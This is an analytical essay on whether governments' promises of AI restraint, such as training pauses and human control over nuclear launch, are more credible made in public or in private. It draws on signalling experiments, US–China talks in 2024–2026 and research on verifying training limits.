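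The players could not talk to each other, so they could signal only through moves with money at stake. Since the moves that risked the least money revealed little, a bare promise to pause AI training would probably reveal even less. A government might do better to first postpone a medium-sized training run in a way its rival could check, and only then offer to postpone its largest. Even a rival with equally good intentions may not respond.

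Words may matter more than this suggests. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play a game for money in which a defender tries to keep others out. They found that cheap talk could substantially change how its targets behaved. But the messages were meant to deter, and a rival has more reason to be sceptical of a promise than of a threat.

### Whether people read costly signals as theory expects

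*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) compared four ways of making a threat costly. Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. Quek randomly varied the kind of cost and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the average ratings.

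| Kind of cost | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk (X has paid and cannot recover it) | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands (X pays only if it does not carry out the threat) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment (X pays over time, whatever it does) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible (X has paid but recovers it by carrying out the threat) | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and a high penalty for backing down both made the threat more believable, but low ones did not. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs made a difference even when low, and high instalment costs were not reliably better than none.

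In the first column, where the cost is zero, all four versions describe the same threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap of 1.34 is almost three times the 0.46 that a high tied-hands penalty added. Respondents were evidently reacting to the wording as well as the cost, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

Reducible costs could suit a promise of restraint, although Quek tested them only with threats. For example, a government could deposit a large sum with a neutral country, which would return it after a year if the government had not carried out a forbidden training run. A sincere government would expect its money back, while an opportunist would expect to lose it if the neutral country could detect the breach. The two governments could arrange this in private, so the promise would not depend on voters to punish a government that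 broke it.

Senders and receivers may see a signal differently. Quek also describes his earlier experiments, published in 2016, in which people played signalling games for money online and in a laboratory. Players he had assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying did convey information. But receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Of those who received a free threat, 51 per cent gave way online and 56 per cent in the laboratory. A government could similarly make a real sacrifice to show its sincerity and fail to change its rival's mind.

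Professional politicians might read signals better than these players did. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. They found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how the politicians, like the public, judged a state's resolve. Quek takes this as a sign that elites may process costly signals much as other people do. The difference from his 2016 result may be related to the method, since survey respondents only say what they think, while players in his games faced consequences for bad decisions.

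The Knesset results make it more plausible that decision-makers notice when a leader has tied his hands, as a public declaration is supposed to do. But the politicians were judging resolve, and someone who believes a costly threat may still suspect that a costly promise is a trick. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of American negativity bias, observes that most experiments on costly signals have focused on hostile ones and few have tested reassurance. It finds that people believe costly signals only under certain conditions.

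Public statements also reach the other country's voters. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016), a survey experiment on presidential approval, found that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader increased the approval a president could expect from going to war and reduced the value of a compromise. A president who announced a pause in AI training while boasting that her country would win the race might therefore make it harder for the rival's leader to reciprocate. A private promise would avoid this risk. The experiment concerned hostile rhetoric, so it does not show whether friendly rhetoric would make compromise more popular.

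### How harshly voters judge secrecy

The theory of shared secrets assumes that exposure would hurt a leader at home. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tested whether Americans object to secrecy itself. In November 2018 she ran three survey experiments, each with about 1,000 adults. Respondents read two stories, one about a repressive dictator and the other about a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government intervened in both, but it informed the public in one and kept the operation completely secret in the other. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

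| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the outcome was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Some respondents told that the public opposed intervention | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy gave no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Respondents disliked secrecy, especially when it served no purpose, but they cared much more about results. Myrick repeated the basic version with another 1,000 adults, who gave only one rating after reading the whole story. Secrecy had an even smaller effect in this version, and success mattered at least four times as much.

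These figures allow a rough check on the theory. In the earlier illustration of a shared secret, an opportunist stayed silent only if he stood to lose at least 1.22 times as much from exposure as he gained from deceit. If breaking a promise gained a leader as much approval as a successful operation, about 1.2 points, exposure would have to lower his approval by about 1.46 points. Averaged over each experiment, the largest penalty for secrecy was 0.89 points before respondents knew the outcome and 0.55 afterwards. Even among respondents who read that the government had sent only money and weapons, and had done so secretly although secrecy gave no advantage, the penalty before they knew the outcome was 1.02. On this evidence, resentment of secrecy alone is too weak to deter an opportunist from deceit.

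Exposure would also reveal a policy that voters might dislike. In the second experiment, some respondents read that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed intervention. This lowered their first rating by another 0.31 points, bringing the combined penalty to about 0.89, well below 1.46. Respondents also did not object more strongly to secrecy when they knew that the government was defying public opinion.

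A secret promise to a rival could still do more damage than these operations did. Respondents judged help for rebels against a dictator, whereas a promise to hold back in an AI race could look like collusion with an enemy. Average approval can also hide intense opposition from a small group. Nixon worried about particular factions and the government of Taiwan, whose views didn't have to match the average voter's. The theory therefore remains plausible for leaders whose determined opponents would hate the promise itself.

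A more serious problem is that the penalty may fall on a sincere leader instead of a deceptive one. Across the three experiments, a secret success scored between 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than an open failure, which supports the earlier suspicion that voters would forgive a leader who had deceived the enemy and won. A sincere leader could face a leak at any time during the pause, before anyone knew whether it had worked, which is when secrecy lowered scores most in the experiments. If the rival then raced ahead, she would also have to explain the failure.

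Public declarations rely on a penalty for breaking them, and there is also some evidence for that penalty. Cebul and colleagues cite Levy and others (2015), who found that leaders suffer audience costs when they enter a conflict after publicly promising restraint. Voters can therefore punish leaders for breaking a promise to hold back, as well as for abandoning a threat. But sending soldiers to war is visible and the soldiers may die, so voters might be more forgiving of a government that restarted a training run.

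### An experiment that would compare the channels

Participants in the missing experiment would advise a government whose rival had promised not to train an AI model above a stated size for a year. Everyone would read the promise in the same words. The researchers would randomly vary three details:

- whether the rival's president made the promise on television or in a confidential call
- whether her voters favoured or opposed a pause
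- whether foreign observers could detect a forbidden training run

Another group would read about the same rival without a promise. All participants would estimate how likely the rival was to hold back. They would also say whether their own government should slow down, because someone might believe the promise and still consider it too dangerous to rely on.

An experiment could help distinguish the theories by varying what the rival's voters want. A shared secret should make the private promise more believable when those voters oppose a pause, while audience costs should make the public promise more believable when they want one. A third possibility, based on Farrell and Gibbons's model, is that a public promise gains credibility if the pause is mildly unpopular. An experiment that did not mention the voters might find no average difference between private and public promises even if the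 first two theories were both right.

Such a survey would need only about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in belief between a private and a public promise. That is about the size of the effect that China's record had on belief in its assurance. To detect an equally large change in that difference depending on what voters wanted, the survey would need about 400 people in each of four groups, or 1,600 in all.

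Participants who read that a promise is secret may assume that the president is weak at home or has something to hide, and react to that assumption rather than to the channel. The scenario would therefore have to give her the same political strength and record of honesty in every version. Asking participants to act as advisers, as Cebul and colleagues did, would also help, because an adviser could plausibly know about a secret promise.

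A survey can show which promise people believe but not whether they are right to believe it. To test that, researchers could add a third player, representing voters, to a game like Yoder and Haynes's. In the public version, this player would hear the promise and could fine the sender for breaking it. In the private version, only the rival would hear the promise, but the rival could reveal it to the third player, who could then impose a fine. The researchers would count how many sincere and opportunist players made the promise in each version, use those counts to work out how much the promise should change the rival's mind, and compare the result with what the rival believed.

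Quek already tried part of this design in a laboratory experiment on audience costs as signals of reassurance, published in 2017 and cited by Yoder and Haynes. A full comparison should also include people outside the United States, since the surveys by Cebul and colleagues, Quek and Myrick all used American respondents.

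## What governments have said about AI restraint in public and in private

As far as is publicly known, by the end of November 2026 neither the United States nor China had promised the other that it would delay or forgo a large AI training run. They had mostly promised to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, behind closed doors. Beforehand, American officials told reporters they would not negotiate over policies protecting American technology. Afterwards, the White House said the two sides had exchanged views on managing the risks of AI, and the Americans had raised concerns about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's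 AI industry.

Neither summary contains a promise of restraint. This is weak evidence of what the delegates said to each other, because a government that had received a confidential assurance would have left it out. Complaints were the safest thing to publish, since they let each government show its public that it had stood up to the other.

On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Lima. Both governments then announced that the two men had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This public declaration promised restraint, because a state might react faster to an attack if it let a computer order the launch.

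But the promise required little sacrifice. The United States already had this policy, and in May of that year a State Department official had urged China and Russia to adopt it too. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise, like Johnson's cut in nuclear material, was weak evidence of whether the sender would hold back when restraint required a large sacrifice. Biden left office nine weeks after making the promise, and the leaders had not defined control, which might mean anything from long deliberation to an officer approving a computer's recommendation within two minutes.

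### The talks that began in September 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' summaries of the visit and finds that both claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

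The first talks on AI took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry confirmed the talks four days later, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no details of the discussion. Because economic officials lead these talks, either side could offer AI restraint in return for trade concessions. The other would then have to judge whether the restraint would outlast the trade truce, which has a deadline in January.

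After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, as the seventh of eight items.

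Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than any human. A later promise that super intelligence would never launch a military operation would cover every AI system as the officials use the term, but perhaps no existing system as those researchers use it.

The promises the US and Chinese governments made in September do not limit how fast either can train models. They also do not specify which incidents the governments would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one reportable incident might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on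 serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Honest use of the channel might still make a later promise of restraint more believable. A government that repeatedly admitted embarrassing accidents its rival had not detected would begin to build the record of good conduct that rivals in a new technology lack. Reporting an attack on the rival's own hospital would show less candour, because the rival would probably have found out anyway. The two governments could also use the channel for private assurances. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how they protect sensitive information.

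Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. By Trager's reasoning, private promises of restraint are also hardest to believe when the race is close.

The two governments planned another exchange for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on the 10th he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they told each other.

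### Two accounts of a meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

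Chinese state media gave a less definite account. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His words cover AI in general rather than military operations, and they do not describe an agreement.

Both accounts may be accurate, but they expose the two leaders to different penalties. If an American AI system launched an attack by itself, voters who had heard Bessent could accuse Trump of breaking his word. Chinese readers of the official account would know only that Xi favoured human control. Foreign governments could quote Bessent to Beijing, but Beijing could reply that he had misreported the conversation.

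Bessent's wording also varied. His phrase "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. A general might meet that standard by approving a campaign and leaving every later decision to software. Neither government had explained how the arrangement would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

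A leader who gives a rival a private assurance cannot be sure it will stay private. In 2026, Chinese state media reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing did not disclose the same assurance when Nixon gave it to Zhou in 1972. Disclosure could do far less harm to Trump than to Nixon, because Clinton had said the same thing publicly in 1998.

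Trump also told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump had about two years left in office, so his assurance might not outlast his term. Zhou had the same concern about Nixon's assurances in 1972.

The table lists the main exchanges between the two governments.

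| Exchange | Channel | What the governments disclosed | Promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Private | Topics and complaints | None disclosed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Public | Human control over nuclear use | Yes, but narrow |
| New York, September 2026 | Private | That they had discussed AI | None disclosed |
| Washington, September 2026 | Public | AI dialogue and incident channel | No |
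| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Private, then described by each side | Human involvement in military decisions (US), human control of AI (China) | Yes, in the American account |

### Public statements against slowing down

During Xi's September visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the day of his talks in Shenzhen, he announced that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged coordination on AI safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

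On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. When Bessent described the agreement on military AI in an interview, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Xi's public language was more conciliatory. At the White House he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*. But a country that is behind in AI has reason to ask the country ahead for cooperation whether or not it plans to show restraint itself. Bessent said China was meanwhile trying to develop its own chips.

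Chinese analysts could reasonably conclude that the American statements were consistent. Bessent said the agreement on military operations had nothing to do with competition, and a government can keep people involved in decisions to attack while training more capable models as fast as it can. But the agreement was not the kind of sacrifice that makes a disclaimer credible in Trager's two-issue model, because it is hard to see what the United States could have gained by threatening to let AI start a war.

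Trump's refusal to slow down is easier to believe than a promise to slow down would have been, because an opportunist trying to lull China would have promised a pause. Even so, a government that secretly planned to slow down might say the same things as Trump if voters or companies opposed a slowdown. Suppose Chinese analysts think that 40 of 100 governments in this position plan to slow down. If 30 of those 40 would deny it in public, and 57 of the other 60 would also say they are pressing on, a denial lowers the chance of a planned slowdown only from 40 to 34 per cent. If only 10 of the 40 would deny it, the chance falls to 15 per cent. The analysts therefore need to know how much domestic pressure Trump is under to sound confident. The mixed messages make this harder, as they did in the Berlin data, where public statements varied more than private ones.

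A president who has publicly vowed never to stifle AI makes it harder for himself to announce a pause later, because supporters who wanted a race may punish him for it. He would also have more to lose if a rival revealed that he had secretly promised a pause. On Yarhi-Milo's theory, his public vow would therefore make the secret promise more persuasive. This is speculative, and such a promise may never have been made, but it means a rival should not automatically treat a leader's public boasts as proof that his private assurances are false.

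Two governments may have exchanged private assurances on AI without anyone else knowing, so the public record cannot show that none exist. American officials denied Kennedy's private assurance on Turkey for decades. The public record also cannot show that a secret promise has been broken. A government that starts another large training run, for example, may have made a promise that covers only models above a certain size or certain military uses.

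### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a more specific public promise about AI development than either government has. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Competitors could read the promise, but Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

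A new version without this commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued. Anthropic said it would publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

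Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

The change did not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. The company put its annualised revenue at about 14 billion dollars that February, and Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that it had passed 65 billion by the end of July. Customers were paying for useful models, so the growth does not show that they approved of the change or had even heard of it. Anthropic may have lost trust among researchers and employees who valued the original pledge, but that is harder to measure than revenue.

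Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, rather than training in secret while claiming to have paused. Competitors who had relied on the pledge would at least have known that it no longer applied. Governments could also withdraw promises openly, and they may be penalized much less for cancelling a promise with an explanation than for being caught breaking it. Anthropic also continued to hold back in some ways, and said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

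The case is only a limited guide to how states would behave. A government can pass a law requiring every company in its territory to pause, which would remove much of Kaplan's objection to stopping alone. No authority can reliably impose the same rule on the United States and China. Customers and employees can leave a company within weeks, but voters may have to wait years for an election, and citizens of an autocracy may never get one. A company may lose its business if it misjudges its competitors, while a state may fear for its security. Companies also have less freedom to make private promises, because a secret agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law.

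## What each channel would cost for an AI promise

Governments could promise much more about AI than they have so far, and the better channel may depend on the promise. A government might promise not to train, for a year, any model using more than a stated amount of computing, not to give AI authority over nuclear launch, or not to attack a rival's civilian infrastructure with the most capable AI models.

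*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI, using the four kinds of cost that Quek had compared. Governments could tie their hands with public policy statements, sink costs in facilities for testing models, take on instalment costs by accounting for the chips in data centres, or accept reducible costs by investing in models that are easier to interpret. Some of these are weak evidence of restraint, because a government that meant to race would also find good testing facilities useful. CSET warned that governments and companies can send conflicting messages, and that the openness a signal requires can conflict with privacy and security. It also advised leaders to consider which channel they use to convey their intentions.

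No study has compared private and public versions of these three promises. The table's entries are inferences from the theories and cases already described and from technical work on AI agreements.

| | Limit on training for a year | No AI authority over nuclear launch | No AI attacks on civilian infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the rival detect a breach? | Only sometimes | Hardly ever in peacetime | The attack, but often not the attacker |
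| Who at home would punish a breach? | Voters who want caution | Legislators and most voters | Very few people |
| Who would resent the promise? | AI companies, hawks | Almost nobody | Some military and intelligence officials |
| Who else must hear it? | AI companies, allies that make chips | Commanders, protected allies | Military and intelligence agencies |
| What does the sender forfeit if believed? | The chance that the rival gives up | Some power to deter | Some power to coerce |
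| Better channel | Private talks, then public | Public | Public rule, private complaints |

### Whether a rival could catch a forbidden training run

A government could break a promise to limit training by using a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site must be to escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

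These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater, but that this would be very expensive and cause severe maintenance problems. Mines would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still.

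Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on the limit the government has promised to respect. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements with specific limits, which would ban training runs above thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed.

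| Limit on one training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 289 days |

A site with 10,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10^25 within a month, but it could not exceed a limit of 10^27 during a one-year promise. A high limit is therefore easier to police, though it also permits more training. The danger may be greater than the table shows, because a government could link several hidden sites, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model within the limit.

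Cheating in a known data centre may be simpler. A rival can photograph the building and still not know whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They doubted that spying alone could reliably reveal everything a rival's data centres were running. Monitoring devices attached to networking equipment might take only several months to develop and install, but the rival would have to allow them.

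*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise separates locating chips from checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance. Three rely on features of the chips or on devices attached to them, and this technology still needs work. Governments could use the other three sooner: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. But whistleblower programmes work only if a cheating government needs many accomplices or has disloyal ones.

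Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic in their summary of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. They report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects. That would be less reassuring during a pause, because a covert project could advance while declared projects were halted.

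A promise to limit training therefore needs some other source of credibility. The sender gives up the chance that its rival will quit the race, but in a close race that chance is small. A domestic penalty for breaking the promise, known as an audience cost, might help. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited, though they also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) that found audience costs can make assurances credible. They are more optimistic about having a government deposit assets that it would forfeit if it broke its word, but even a very large deposit might be worth less than a decisive lead in AI.

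A public declaration would at least give voters and whistleblowers a promise to hold the government to. It would also let the government instruct companies openly. Private talks should come first, because the two sides would need to agree on the limit, how to count operations and what each side may inspect.

### Why the nuclear promise can be public

A rival could hardly tell in peacetime whether a state had given AI authority over nuclear launch. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that nuclear command systems are opaque and that governments define them differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI in weapons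 to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

A state that convinces others it will keep humans in charge gives up a possible way to make its nuclear threats more credible. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public. Respondents sometimes found a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader would have less control over whether to back down.

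But an automated system can deter only a rival that knows about it. A state that secretly broke the promise would therefore gain no deterrence, though Schwartz and Horowitz did not test this. It might still break it to make sure that it could retaliate after an attack killed its leaders.

A gradual loss of control seems more likely than a deliberate breach. A president might formally make the decision while relying on an AI warning that he had no time to question. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not AI elsewhere in the command system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American programme that uses AI to analyse information for commanders and includes plans to integrate nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's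 *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that decision-makers should at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it and have time to disregard it.

Almost nobody at home would resent this promise. A statute reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Trump administration reaffirmed human control in May 2026. The reaffirmation covered both informing and executing the president's decisions, so it was broader than Biden's statement with Xi. The public promise has therefore survived a change of president, although it was also easy to keep.

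A government would gain very little by keeping an AI promise secret, and allies who depend on its nuclear protection also have reason to want it. Private talks could still help define the promise. Russia has objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them. Military officers could explain in confidence what a person checks before a launch, without publishing details that would help an attacker.

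### Promising not to attack civilian infrastructure

The victim of a serious attack on its power grid would know that something had happened but might not know who was responsible. Harack and colleagues note that states can also develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, which makes robust agreements about their creation infeasible. Breaking a ban on their use would at least require doing something the victim might notice.

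If the promise covered only frontier models, the victim would also have to work out which tools the attacker had used. American AI companies look for customers who use their models for cyberattacks, but Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success. The companies would presumably detect less misuse if a government ran the model on its own computers. A promise not to attack civilian infrastructure by any means would be easier to check, but governments may be unwilling to give up so much.

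Such a promise might mean giving up leverage, as a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024 suggests. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, Chinese officials at the meeting linked years of intrusions into the networks of American ports, water utilities and airports to US support for Taiwan. If they meant this as a warning, China would have lost some leverage over Taiwan by making a believable promise to stop. By Trager's reasoning, that loss would make the promise more credible, although an opportunist might make the same promise to get its rival to relax its defences.

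Voters would probably not learn about a breach, and some would approve if they did. Military and intelligence officials are more likely to resent the promise, because they would lose an option they value. They would also need to know about the promise to keep it.

A public declaration seems better for stating the rule, since it reaches everyone who might carry out an attack and lets other countries ask for the same protection. A private channel seems better for complaints, because a victim could show the rival some evidence without publicly revealing how it was obtained. This conclusion is the least certain of the three, because neither channel would identify an attacker who had concealed his role.

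### What going public would cost

Suppose a president publicly promises a one-year pause, and three months in, her spies report that the rival is still racing. She must either lose another nine months or break her word, perhaps without being able to publish her evidence. Baker and colleagues think fear of one-sided restraint could make states refuse limits they cannot verify. They report that American and Chinese lawmakers already appear to have backed away from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind.

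The promise may also reveal how far ahead or behind a country is. If a government promises not to exceed 10^27 operations, others may infer that it could have passed that limit within the year. If they later learn that it never had enough chips, the government will appear to have given up nothing. A private assurance gives the rival the same clues but hides them from investors, allies and third countries. Inspections would reveal more, so a government that was behind might refuse them.

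Opponents at home could attack the terms as well as the pause. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions would attract Beijing but are the most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would be easier to accept in Washington but less attractive to Beijing. Announcing the terms would start the domestic dispute immediately, while keeping them secret would delay it and give opponents the secrecy to object to as well.

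Countries that promised nothing could use a pause to catch up. If a third country was 18 months behind, a year's pause could leave it six months behind. It would gain the same year if the pause were secret, but a publicly announced date would help it decide when to hire engineers and buy chips. However, the two leading countries could publicly press it to join a declared pause, which they could not do while hiding their own.

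In its study of American support for "democratic AI", CSET notes that public statements of such support can also offend partners who do not share the same values and expose the government to charges of hypocrisy. A president who publicly promised to spare civilian infrastructure would risk the same charge if anyone revealed that her own country had attacked such infrastructure before.

### What going private would cost

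The Geneva meeting also shows that private talks may not stay secret and that those present may interpret them differently. The Chinese remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, and most but not all of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* presented them in its summary as a plain confirmation. A private promise of restraint could have the same problems, and outsiders would be less able to settle the dispute by consulting a text.

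A rival that used a secret pause to blackmail the president would probably ask for advanced chips, and each concession would be another secret it could threaten to reveal.

Secrecy would also exclude allies whose help the two governments need. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, while TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and three firms make the specialised memory. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory firms are South Korean. Tracking new chips from the factory would be difficult without telling these firms' governments why. If those governments later discovered a secret agreement, they might doubt other American assurances.

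A later leader may not feel bound by a private promise. Patell and Guest call the general problem a "type shift": a state's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds. Signalling models usually assume this does not happen. A one-year promise avoids much of the problem if no election falls within the year. Like Kennedy's pledge on Cuba, a promise about nuclear launch has no obvious end date, so a successor needs to know about it.

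### Why companies make secrecy harder

Kennedy needed to tell very few people about the Jupiter deal because the military could remove the missiles without knowing why. But private companies do much of the world's frontier AI training, so a president who secretly promised to limit it would have to change the plans of people who do not work for her.

She could try to slow the companies down without telling them why. Officials might delay a permit or demand a long security review so that a company postponed its training run. But each delay would need a legal basis, and the company might challenge it in court or rent chips abroad. The rival might also see the delay as ordinary bureaucracy rather than restraint.

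The rival would probably also blame the government if a company that did not know about the promise accidentally breached it. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A promise that covered only the government's own training runs would avoid this problem but would leave most of the race unrestricted.

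The president could instead tell the companies' chief executives, who would have to tell some of the people who plan training runs, allocate chips, manage budgets and give legal advice. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the promise within a year, independently of the others. With nine officials, as in the Jupiter deal, the chance of a leak is 9 per cent. If ten people at each of five companies also know, it rises to 45 per cent.

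In the earlier illustration of a shared secret, a sincere leader stopped making the promise once the chance of a leak passed 40 per cent. If each person told had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, she could tell at most 50 people. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but whatever the real risk per person, each additional person brings her closer to the point where even a sincere leader would rather say nothing.

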